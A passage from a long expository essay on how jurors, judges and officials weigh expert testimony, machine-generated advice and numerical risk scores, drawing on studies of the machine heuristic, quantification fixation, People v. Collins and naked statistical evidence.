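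An expert's confidence may have a stronger effect. In another of the Phoenix experiments, an examiner who said the defendant was definitely the source of the print or bite mark was over three times as likely to get a guilty verdict as one who said only that the evidence was "consistent" with him. Schweitzer treats this as an effect of expressed certainty, but "definitely the source" is also a stronger claim about the evidence, and jurors may have responded to that. Jurors at first paid little attention to forensic evidence in the defendant's favour, but after they deliberated, it mattered nearly as much as the examiner's certainty. The jurors in *Science in the Jury Box* likewise understood DNA evidence better after deliberation. Discussion seems to help people pay more attention to the content, but a judge or call screener reading a risk score may have nobody to discuss it with.

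People's existing beliefs about a method also affect how much an expert persuades them. When an examiner conceded that identifications can be wrong, jurors lost confidence in bite mark evidence but became slightly more confident in fingerprint evidence. Most research on what makes an expert credible to jurors has used mock jurors, as McCarthy Wilcox and NicDaeid point out. People deciding a real case may respond differently.

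### Are judges better at assessing experts?

Judges have more practice with expert witnesses than jurors do. Since the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal judges have had to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Court suggested that they consider whether evidence could prove the theory false (falsifiability), whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether the field generally accepts it, and how often the method produces errors.

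In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state court judges about these criteria. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% of error rates. The poor understanding of error rates is more worrying for risk scores, because a judge who reads that a defendant is "high risk" needs to know how often people with that label do not reoffend. In New York, 46% of them did not. However, the survey is 25 years old, and a judge who can't explain the term "error rate" may still think to ask how often a tool is wrong.

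A more direct test is to show judges good and bad research. Margaret Bull Kovera describes one experiment in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify in a sexual harassment case, using her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some versions of the study were sound. Others lacked a control group, had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) or allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the outcome. The researchers also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

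Kovera and McAuliff (2000) report in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* that 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and that neither the study's quality nor peer review affected their decisions. Scientific training helped somewhat. Trained judges rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than other judges did, but they were no better at dealing with a missing control group or the experimenter's expectations.

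Most of these judges would have excluded even a sound study that a peer-reviewed journal had approved, so the credential did not persuade them. Their mistake was to treat good and bad research alike. In a later experiment by Chorn and Kovera (2019), judges tended to err toward admitting evidence. They were likely to allow an expert's testimony about a student's intelligence whether or not the psychological test the expert had used was reliable. This result is more relevant to risk scores, because a psychological test resembles a risk score more closely than a laboratory study does. Together, the two results suggest that difficulty with the content can lead a judge to accept or reject an expert, depending on the case.

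Jurors can take a judge's decision to admit evidence as a sign that the evidence is sound. In the experiment reported in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, people were less critical of expert evidence, and more persuaded by it, when it was presented in a trial than when they saw it elsewhere. Telling them that the judge had evaluated it had no further effect, apparently because they had already assumed this. Officials might similarly assume that a score has been evaluated if their agency has adopted it.

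### Advice from a machine

Computers have no degrees or years of service, but people may still regard them as a kind of expert. An early test used expert systems, which are programs that apply rules designed to imitate a specialist's reasoning. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, gave 84 people the same arguments, attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. People thought the expert system was more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as if-then rules. The experiment measured people's beliefs about machines, which may or may not affect their decisions. A year later, Dijkstra used Petty and Cacioppo's theory to study why people agree with an expert system even when it is wrong.

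In 2008, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar gave the name "machine heuristic" to the rule of thumb that a choice made by a machine must be objective and free of bias. He based it partly on an experiment in which people read news stories that either a computer or a human editor had supposedly selected. They thought the computer's stories were of higher quality than the editor's, but no more credible or likeable.

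People also associate machines with less flattering qualities. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used surveys of several hundred people to develop a scale for measuring how strongly a person holds this heuristic. It identified six groups of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. Someone who mainly thinks of machines as fair may welcome a risk score, while someone who thinks of them as rigid may expect it to miss what is unusual about a case.

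Most later tests of the machine heuristic have used news articles, and the results conflict. Jung and colleagues found in 2017 that both journalists and the public rated automated news higher in quality than news written by people, while Melin and colleagues found the opposite in 2018. A 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments found no overall difference in credibility. In a 2019 study by Liu and Wei, readers considered machine-written news more objective but thought a human author had more expertise. People can evidently trust a machine to be impartial without thinking it knows much about the subject.

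Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, tried to find out why the results conflict. He gave 820 Americans an article about the weather or the stock market, credited to either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Half received a notice about the author before reading. Among those who didn't, only about half could later say who had written the article, so some earlier experiments may have found no effect because readers had overlooked the label.

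Even so, the machine label did not make the article more believable. Readers rated its credibility at 5.04 out of 7 when they thought an algorithm had written it and 5.24 when they thought a person had. The difference appeared only among those who had received the notice. Waddell also asked whether news by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias. The average answer was 2.89 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, so most participants probably rejected the machine heuristic when they saw it written down. They might still use it without thinking, but the article's supposed author had no significant effect on their answers. Waddell collected the data in July 2023, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

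The results may be weak because readers can judge a news article, such as a weather report, for themselves. Under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, a label of expertise should then influence them less than it would for technical advice or a prediction like a risk score, which they can't judge themselves.

### The same advice under different labels

Financial advice is harder for a layperson to judge, and two papers from 2026 examine how labels affect people's judgment of it. *Trustworthy FinAInce (2026)* describes an experiment with advice written in the style of an AI system, a professional expert or an online community. Participants saw the advice with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Each person judged all three styles across four financial scenarios, and the researchers rotated the styles so that every scenario appeared in each style. This design let the researchers separate the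 effect of the label from the effect of the text.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice (2026)* reports that, of the same three styles, AI-style advice benefited most from a change of label. People rated it 0.47 standard deviations higher, both overall and for how well it suited the situation, when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this moderate effect means that a random rating of the advice with the expert label would be higher than a random rating without it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. This was the clearest result of many comparisons, and results selected that way tend to overestimate the true effect.

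Changing the label on the professional's advice made comparatively little difference. The content also mattered. When both texts were labeled "AI", people found the professional's advice easier to read and less misleading than the AI-style advice. When both were labeled "Expert", they still found the AI-style text harder to read. The label improved people's opinion of the advice but didn't hide differences they could notice for themselves.

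A risk score reveals much less about its quality than written advice does. A reader can see that a paragraph of advice is confusing or ignores her circumstances, but a score of 36% looks the same whether the formula behind it is good or bad. A label of expertise might therefore matter more for a score. The financial experiments cannot settle this, because they measured people's opinions of advice, while official decisions affect other people's liberty or children.

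## Why do numbers look objective?

A percentage on a screen has no obvious author, whereas a probation officer who calls someone high risk is plainly giving their own opinion, which another officer might not share. Historians and sociologists have traced how officials came to value numbers for this apparent lack of an author, and psychologists have tested whether people give information more weight when it comes as a number.

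### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995; new edition 2020), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt fixed quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement and are powerful enough to challenge it. An official whom politicians or competitors suspect of favouritism is safer with a calculation that others can repeat than with the case-by-case judgement open to an expert whom everyone trusts. Porter rejects the explanation that officials took up numbers because numbers had worked so well in physics and chemistry.

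Experts often accept such rules reluctantly. In *The greatest number*, Porter and Florin's interview about the book, Porter says that professionals left to themselves would adjust their methods to the situation and make exceptions, as doctors long did. Accountants and public engineers often lacked the standing to do this.

Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, harbours and flood defences. Members of Congress wanted these projects for their own districts, so any choice between them could look like a political favour. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), Congress told the Corps in 1927 to study every major river basin in the country, and the Corps used some cost and benefit figures to discipline its growing programmes. The Flood Control Act of 1936 made a formal comparison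 of costs and benefits compulsory. Porter has called the act one of Congress's heroic efforts "to control its own bad habits".

In *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter writes that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so the Corps had little need for standard methods. That changed around 1940, when utility companies and railroads began to attack the figures. The Corps also quarrelled with other federal agencies that calculated benefits differently, and the agencies tried to settle these disputes by agreeing on common rules. Economists took an interest only later. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (Porter, 2007) describes cost-benefit analysis as a practical tool that engineers were already using by then.

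French state engineers also calculated the benefits of public works, but they belonged to a prestigious elite and kept more freedom to use their own judgement. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a critical account by a campaigning research group, makes the same comparison. It argues that politicians and other agencies could challenge American engineers more easily than French or British ones.

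The American rule required that benefits divided by costs exceed 1.0, but people still had to decide what counted as a benefit and how much it was worth. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) notes that these figures were negotiable and changed with the politics. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $5 million a year for 50 years. Planners have to discount future benefits because money is worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the benefits are worth about $129 million today and the ratio is 1.29. At 5%, they are worth about $91 million and the ratio is 0.91. Two planners who agree on every fact about the river can therefore reach opposite verdicts, and someone who sees only the ratio can't tell why.

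*In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the Army Corps of Engineers as mixing the objective with the subjective. The Corps had to keep its reputation for scientific impartiality while respecting the customs of Congress. The review also says physicists rely a good deal on mutual trust, which supports Porter's view that numerical rules are not simply a habit borrowed from science.

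Porter's evidence consists of historical cases, so it cannot show how often distrust is the main reason officials adopt a formula. They have other reasons to adopt one, since formulas may be cheaper than interviews, can handle large caseloads, and usually predict at least as well as professionals do. His argument explains why a parole board under attack might want a score, but a score it adopts for self-protection may still be a good one.

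### Following a rule and being right

Porter says that people who call a measurement objective hope, among other things, that any two experts would get the same result. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the closely related ideal of following a procedure that leaves no room for personal judgement. They trace this ideal through scientific atlases, the collections of pictures from which scientists learned what a skeleton, a plant or a crystal looks like. In the eighteenth century, a good illustrator was expected to correct a specimen's flaws and show the ideal type. During the nineteenth century, many scientists came to see such corrections as a temptation they had to resist.

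Their best-known example is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who studied the splashes that drops make when they hit a surface. For years he watched them by brief flashes of light and drew the symmetrical shapes he saw. When he managed to photograph the splashes in 1894, they turned out to be irregular. Worthington realised that he had been treating the irregularities as accidents and drawing an ideal splash.

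A method can be mechanical without being accurate, though the two qualities are easy to confuse in Worthington's case because the mechanical method was also the more accurate one. If a rule labeled everyone born on an even-numbered day "high risk", all officials would apply it in the same way, whatever their biases or moods, but it would predict nothing. The faulty OxRec software was as impersonal as correct software would have been. An official who calls a score objective may mean that it does not depend on who calculates it, that it is accurate, or that it is fair, but using a fixed rule ensures only the first.

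According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch probation service adopted its tools to make its advice as objective as possible and to have its officers rely less on gut feeling. It also hoped to give officers information about people similar to their clients, since they often never learn whether a client reoffended. These are sensible aims. In *The greatest number*, Porter and Florin discuss welfare officials who decide by their own sense of who is in need. Porter thinks such officials may favour people close to them, even without meaning to, and that this system is especially bad for people whom others see as different. He would still let professional discretion temper the rules, because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation.

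### Turning different things into one quantity

Before a rule can produce a single number, someone has to express unlike things in the same unit. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) call this commensuration. Prices are the most familiar example. They let a shopper compare a haircut with a sack of potatoes. Once everything is in one unit, differences in kind become differences in amount, and people can add things up and trade them off. This makes a complicated decision manageable, but the people making it lose sight of whatever the unit leaves out.

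Some people refuse to rate what they value against other things. Espeland studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the reservation of the Fort McDowell Yavapai. The planners tried to compare the dam with its alternatives by rating the effects of each, including those on the Yavapai. The Yavapai replied that their land was part of who they were and that no payment could make up for it. Giving the land even a very high value would have conceded that the government could compensate them for its loss.

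Risk scores also convert unlike things into one unit. On OxRec's scale for violent reoffending, being a woman lowers the total about 3.3 times as much as drug misuse raises it. On the PSA's scale for missing court, one recent missed date counts as much as a pending charge and an earlier conviction together. No judge would naturally think of a person this way, but it is fine for prediction, because the weights only measure how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome. It becomes a problem when a reader treats the total as a measure of the whole person or of what that person deserves.

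Numbers can also create distance. In his book, Porter describes middle-class philanthropists and social workers in the early twentieth century who used statistics to learn about people they did not know and often did not care to know. He also thinks a public authority can hardly be both impartial and close to everyone it deals with.

### From parole tables to child protection checklists

Parole boards were among the first authorities to use prediction tables, and the circumstances fit Porter's argument well. In the 1920s critics accused the Illinois parole board of releasing dangerous men, and its chairman asked researchers from three universities to examine the system. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois institutions. In 1928 he published a table for predicting who would violate parole.

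Burgess compared the men on 21 factors, such as the type of offence, work record and marital status. A man received one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group that had broken parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 points or more, 1.5% broke parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer. In the 1930s Illinois began to employ "sociologist-actuaries" to calculate a prediction for each prisoner who applied for parole.

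The table looks less impersonal on closer inspection. One of the 21 factors was the man's "social type", with categories such as "hobo", "ne'er-do-well" and "farm boy", and somebody had to decide which category fit each man. Burgess also gave every factor the same weight, however closely it was related to breaking parole. He tested the table on the same men whose records he had used to build it, so it would probably have done worse with new ones. The points still made the board's decisions easier to defend, because the board could now cite the records of thousands of earlier cases.

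In the early 1970s, critics complained that the federal parole board decided arbitrarily and gave prisoners no proper reasons. The board responded with a table that combined the seriousness of the offence with a "salient factor score", a short points scale for the risk of failure on parole. Each cell gave the usual range of months a prisoner would serve, and officials who went outside the range had to explain why.

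Points-based checklists spread through American child protection mainly in the 1980s and 1990s. Reports of abuse had risen sharply, and agencies faced public anger and lawsuits when children they already knew about died. Michigan adopted one from a system called Structured Decision Making. A caseworker answers questions about things like earlier reports, the number of children and the parents' drug use. She adds up the points on separate scales for abuse and neglect, and the higher total sets the family's risk level.

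Other agencies used checklists that panels of experts had agreed on, and had workers rate a family's problems on scales. These also produced numbers, but the worker had to decide how serious each problem was. In the late 1990s, Christopher Baird, Dennis Wagner and their colleagues had several people rate the same case files with different systems. The raters agreed with one another much more often when they used Michigan's checklist. Baird and Wagner's organisation had developed that checklist, so it had an interest in the result. But the finding is plausible, because two workers are more likely to agree on how many earlier reports a family has had than on whether a mother's parenting skills deserve a 3 or a 4.

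Software calculates the AFST score from records that the county already holds, so caseworkers do not answer any questions to produce it. Personal judgement enters earlier, when a neighbour decides to report a family or a worker decides what to write in the file.

### Numbers against words

Historical cases show why officials like to present numbers, but not how numbers affect the people who read them. The largest set of experiments on this is in Chang, Kirgios and colleagues' *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), which reports 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. In each experiment, participants chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number, and showed the other in words, symbols or a bar graph.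 In 20 of the experiments, people were more likely to choose an option when the attribute it was better on was shown as a number. The other experiment tested a possible explanation.

In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined that they were managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. Engineer A had a 95% chance of advancing in the company and a 70% chance of staying. Engineer B had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw these figures, and others saw "almost certain", "likely", "very good chance" and "highly likely" instead. The researchers had matched the phrases to the numbers using earlier research on how people understand them. They also told participants what each phrase meant, for example that "almost certain" stood for 95%, so everyone had the same information.

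| What participants saw as a number | Share who chose engineer A |
|---|---|
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Most people preferred engineer B, who was more likely to stay, and seeing only numbers rather than only words made no statistically reliable difference. Support for engineer A rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was. Changing which chance was a number therefore changed the choice of roughly one participant in five, although the engineers were the same throughout.

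Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation" and explain it partly by comparison fluency, the ease with which people can use information to judge a difference. People can easily see that 95% is 15 points more than 80%, but the difference between "likely" and "highly likely" is harder to judge, even with a key that translates the phrases. They then give more weight to the difference they can judge easily.

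To test this explanation, the researchers made the numbers harder to compare. Another 2,000 people chose between two plans for a park, one with greater benefits to the community and one that was more efficient. When the scores were simple (75/100 and 25/100), 84.1% chose the more beneficial park if benefits were given as numbers, compared with 75.0% if efficiency was given as numbers. Other participants saw the same values as awkward fractions (51/68 and 23/92). Among them, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the advantage of the numerical attribute reversed slightly.

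In an experiment with 602 American adults, the effect was stronger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but people who did better on a test of mathematical ability did not differ reliably from the rest. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports a related finding, that people were tempted to calculate when a problem contained numbers, even if the right answer required no mathematics.

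The experiments gave less support to other explanations. In the one experiment where the researchers asked, participants did not consider an attribute more important because it was in numbers. Precision does not seem to be the reason either, since the effect persisted when the researchers replaced an exact price of $35 with a range from $25 to $45. But Chang and colleagues did not test whether people trust numbers more than words, so their experiments show that numbers can have more influence, not that people regard them as more objective.

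Whether this leads to worse decisions depends on what the number measures. In one experiment, each participant hired a real person and earned a bonus for every trivia question the person answered correctly. Participants could see how the candidates had done in a mathematics game and a game about angles. The mathematics score predicted trivia performance better, and participants earned about 6% less when only the angles score was shown as a number.

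An officer deciding about a client may similarly have a risk of 36% in front of her, along with a note that he has a supportive sister and has "made some progress" in treatment. If the experiments are a good guide, she will give the percentage more weight than she would have given the same prediction in words. That would improve her decision if the score is the best evidence she has, but worsen it if the sister's support matters more. The effect also appeared when people decided whether to book a single hotel, so it doesn't depend on comparing two options. However, none of the main experiments involved officials or predictions of crime, and participants usually had only two facts to consider, so a trained officer with a thick file may behave differently.

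### Meaningless equations and trivial graphs

Comparison fluency applies to numbers that people find easy, but *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) found that mathematics can also impress people who don't understand it. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults online, all with a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. They read the summaries of two published papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100.

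Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two summaries, chosen at random. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither summary mentioned anything the equation could apply to. People still rated a summary 4.7 points higher on average when it contained the extra sentence.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
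|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The gain was statistically reliable only in the last two groups. Experience reading research did not help, since people who had read more than 100 papers showed at least as strong an effect as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training could not judge the equation critically, but he did not measure their skills, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The overall effect was small compared with the spread of individual ratings. Lawyers and social workers would mostly fall into the two groups with a reliable gain, though officials usually see only a formula's result, not the formula.

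A difference in tasks may explain why Eriksson's result seems to conflict with the park experiment, in which awkward fractions lost their influence. People choosing between two parks had to use the numbers, and they relied on them less when the numbers were hard to use. Eriksson's participants only had to rate the research, and an equation they could not follow may have looked like a sign of competence, much as jargon did for the jurors who heard the distinguished cancer expert.

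The evidence on graphs is weaker. In Aner Tal and Brian Wansink's first experiment (2014), participants read that a new drug reduced the risk of catching a cold, and some also saw a simple bar graph that repeated a figure from the text. Tal and Wansink reported that about 97% of those who saw the graph believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who read only the text. They concluded that graphs persuade people by making a claim look scientific.

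Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen (2018) repeated the experiment four times with 623 people in total and found that text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. They also found some sign that the graph helped people understand how well the drug worked, as they had suspected, but the effect was probably very small. The original experiment had only about 60 participants, and Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had misreported data in his research. The replications deserve more weight, and there is little support for the claim that people will believe anything with a graph next to it.

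### Choices that the number conceals

A reader who sees 36% on an OxRec printout cannot see the choices that went into it, including how to define each trait. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* explains that when the developers built the tool in Sweden, they counted a person as working if he had at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, voluntary work and looking after one's children also count, but the weight for having a job still comes from the Swedish data. The Dutch definitions differ from the originals for 11 of the 13 traits.

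Another choice concerns migration background, which the Swedish version took into account. The Dutch probation service left it out because it would have been discriminatory, so officers no longer enter it. But the Dutch version still includes 30.75% of the weight for a migration background when it calculates each client's percentage, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The usual way to remove a trait is to recalculate all the weights without it.

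The labels also depend on a judgement about how likely reoffending must be to count as "high", and the threshold differs between tools. Dutch officers use OxRec for all their clients and may add Static-99R for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Static-99R adds up points from ten questions on matters such as age, earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger. A total of 6 or more is "high", which corresponds to a chance of reoffending of 19.6% or more, according to its developers' documentation. On OxRec, "high" starts at 30% for a violent offence and at 50% for any offence.

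| Predicted chance | Static-99R (sexual offence) | OxRec (violent offence) | OxRec (any offence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Low | Low | Low |
| 15% | Moderate-high | Medium | Low |
| 25% | High | Medium | Low |
| 40% | High | High | Medium |

A 25% chance is thus high on Static-99R and low on OxRec's general scale. The two labels are compatible because Static-99R predicts sexual offences, while OxRec's general scale predicts any offence, including shoplifting. Most people would worry more about a 25% chance of rape than a 25% chance of theft. The periods may also differ, since OxRec's percentages cover one and two years, while Static-99R's developers usually report five-year rates.

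But the comparison shows that the label "high" depends on how bad the offence would be and how much unnecessary restriction people will accept, so it is not a statistical finding. Suppose that an agency restricts everyone labelled "high", that the restriction prevents the offence, and that failing to restrict someone who would reoffend is L times as bad as restricting someone who would not. If p is the chance of reoffending, restriction is the better choice when p × L is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/(1 + L). With a cut-off of 50%, L is 1, so the agency treats the two mistakes as equally bad. L is about 2.3 with a cut-off of 30% and about 4.1 with a cut-off of 19.6%.

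The developers may never have made this calculation, and officers do not automatically restrict people because of a label. But anyone who acts on a cut-off accepts a trade-off of this kind. A judge who thinks unnecessary detention is worse than the developers assumed has good reason to want a higher cut-off, even if she accepts that every percentage is accurate.

She can only do this if she knows the percentage. Static-99R shows officers the points for each question and the label but no percentage, and the inspectorate warns that they may misread the label as a result. Nobody has checked the tool's calibration in the Netherlands, so it is unclear whether Dutch men with 6 points belong in the highest group. OxRec does put its percentage in the report to the court. But of the 97 published judgments the inspectorate found that mentioned OxRec's prediction of general reoffending, only a few gave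 the percentage, and the rest gave just the label.

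## When do people distrust numbers?

Lawyers have long feared that jurors will give numbers too much weight. Chang and colleagues' experiments give this fear some support, since people favoured whichever option did better on the attribute shown as a number. But psychologists have also found that some mock jurors believed a statistic but would not act on it, and that some forecasters stopped using a formula that predicted better than they did.

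### The couple in the yellow car

In June 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police later arrested a married couple, Malcolm and Janet Collins. At the trial, Brooks could not identify Janet, and the neighbour admitted he had been unsure about Malcolm at a police line-up. The prosecutor tried to make up for the weak identification evidence with mathematics, as the Supreme Court of California describes in *People v. Collins* (1968).

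He called a college mathematics instructor, who explained the product rule: the chance that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate chances. The chance of rolling a two with a die is 1/6, so the chance of rolling two in a row is 1/36. The prosecutor then proposed a figure for each of the couple's characteristics. The law professor Laurence Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, lists them:

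| Characteristic | Prosecutor's figure |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Young woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Young woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| All six, multiplied | 1 in 12,000,000 |

He told the jurors that these estimates were conservative and that the real chance of another such couple being there was closer to one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction, with one judge dissenting.

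The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures, and his own witness had said that he could not supply them. The characteristics were not independent either. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so multiplying by 1/4 for the moustache made the couple look much rarer than they were. If every bearded man had a moustache, that factor would have to be dropped, and the result would be 1 in 3 million. The calculation also assumed that the witnesses had seen and remembered everything correctly, and that the driver's beard was not a disguise.

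Even a correct product would have been the chance that a couple picked at random matched the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent. In Tribe's example, 24 million couples could have committed the robbery. About two of them would match, so a couple who matched would have roughly an even chance of being innocent.

In an appendix, the Supreme Court of California calculated the chance that a second matching couple existed. If there are 12 million couples and each has a 1 in 12 million chance of matching, there is a 37% chance that none matches, a 37% chance that exactly one does and a 26% chance that more than one does. The witnesses had seen one such couple, which rules out the first possibility. The chance of a second couple is then 26 out of 63, or about 42% (the court says 41%). This result depends heavily on the number of couples, which nobody knew. With 3 million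 couples, the same formula gives 12%, still far more than 1 in 12 million.

The court believed that the jurors were "unduly impressed by the mystique of the mathematical demonstration". It may have been right, but the verdict alone can't establish this, because nobody knows what the jurors would have decided without the mathematician. They deliberated for about eight hours and took five ballots. They had also heard that Malcolm ran from the police and hid in a neighbour's closet, and that the couple gave different explanations for $35 he had used to pay traffic fines the day after the robbery.

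### What Tribe thought numbers would crowd out

Tribe, who had worked on the *Collins* opinion as a law clerk, thought that even competent mathematics could mislead a jury. He was replying to Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, who had proposed in 1970 that expert witnesses show jurors how to use Bayes' rule to combine a statistic with the rest of the evidence.

Their example was a woman found stabbed to death. Her boyfriend had quarrelled violently with her the night before, and the knife bore a palm print like his, of a kind that at most one person in 1,000 has. Suppose a juror thinks, before hearing about the print, that there is a 25% chance that the boyfriend killed her. Finkelstein and Fairley's calculation raises this to 99.7%:

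0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.001) = 0.997

Tribe noticed that they had left something out. They assumed that a guilty man would certainly leave a print and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. But a killer may wear gloves, and he may also use another man's knife in order to frame him. Tribe supposed that each of these had a 10% chance:

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 0.75

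The chance that the boyfriend is innocent is now 25% instead of 0.3%. Tribe argued that two sophisticated authors had overlooked the possibility of a frame-up because it was awkward to put into the formula, and that jurors would be even more likely to overlook it. He called this "the dwarfing of soft variables". Jurors might also forget that 99.7% is only the chance that the boyfriend used the knife. Murder also depends on what he intended, which no statistic covers.

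The oversight in the palm print example is real, but Tribe had no experiments with jurors. Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, reply that keeping numbers out of a trial leaves jurors to rely on intuition, which has its own biases. In an informal survey by Finkelstein and Fairley, most people arrived at a lower probability of guilt than Bayes' rule would have given, so the number evidently had not overwhelmed them. It is harder to tell whether they gave the print too little weight, because anyone who had thought of gloves and frame-ups should have arrived at a lower figure than the formula did.

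### Two opposite mistakes

A juror can misread the same statistic in favour of either side. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, studied two such mistakes, which they called the prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy. Suppose a suspect and the offender share a trait that 1% of people have. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that there is only a 1% chance that the suspect is innocent, much as the prosecutor did in *Collins*. The defence attorney's fallacy is to reason that the match is practically worthless because, in a city of a million people, 10,000 have the trait.

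The defence attorney's argument would be reasonable if there were no other evidence, because the suspect would then be one of 10,000 equally likely people. But if a juror already thought there was a 20% chance of guilt, the match should raise that to 96% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01)), assuming the offender certainly has the trait. A juror who stays at 20% gives the statistic far too little weight.

Thompson and Schumann asked undergraduates to judge how likely a suspect was to be guilty from written descriptions of the evidence. Some read a statistic worded as the percentage of people with a trait, and others read it as the chance that an innocent person would match. The second wording led to more mistakes in the prosecution's favour. People who misunderstand a statistic can therefore give it too much weight or too little, depending on how an expert words it.

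### Believing a probability but not acting on it

A juror can also understand and believe a statistic but still refuse to decide a case on it. The psychologist Gary Wells demonstrated this in 1992 with a puzzle that lawyers had long discussed. A bus causes an accident, and nobody can say for certain which company owned it. In one version, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the area. In another, a witness whose identifications are right 80% of the time says it was a Blue Bus. In a civil case, the injured person has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not, so 80% should be enough in both versions.

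*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) reports that Wells's mock jurors gave similar estimates of the chance that the company was responsible with both kinds of evidence. But they were much less willing to find it liable when they had only its share of the buses.

Wells thought people want evidence that depends on what actually happened. If the bus was a Red Bus, the witness who said it was blue was wrong, but the Blue Bus Company still runs 80% of the buses. Tribe had made a similar point in terms of probability. The company's share of the buses is the same whoever caused the accident, so a juror can use it as a starting estimate, but it adds nothing about this particular accident.

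An article on Oxford University Press's blog offers a related explanation. A person who blames the Blue Bus Company because of its share of the buses is gambling, and if she is wrong, there is nothing more to explain, whereas if the witness is wrong, we would expect a reason, such as poor light or a lie. Some psychologists suggest instead that jurors ask how easily they can imagine the company being innocent, and they can very easily imagine that one of the other buses was involved.

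Fairness may matter too. If the number of buses each company runs were enough to prove liability, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every accident without a witness, including the 20% it did not cause, and its competitor would never pay. Tribe thought that an injured person who offers only statistics should normally lose unless she can explain why she has nothing better. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues instead that statistics alone should be sufficient even for a criminal conviction. The arithmetic favours this view, at least in the bus case. Over 100 such accidents, always holding the Blue Bus Company liable would be wrong 20 times, and never doing so would be wrong 80 times.

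A risk score resembles the share of buses because it is based on what usually happens with people who have similar records. A judge may therefore believe that a defendant has a 70% chance of rearrest and still feel that this doesn't justify locking him up. But the comparison is loose, because a civil jury has to decide what happened, which a witness might have seen, whereas nobody can witness a future crime. A judge who distrusts a score has to rely on another prediction, usually her own.

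### Experts with and without a formula

In some American death penalty cases, jurors must consider whether the defendant is likely to be violent in the future. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that psychiatrists and psychologists may testify about this. It assumed that jurors could tell rigorous testimony from mere opinion.

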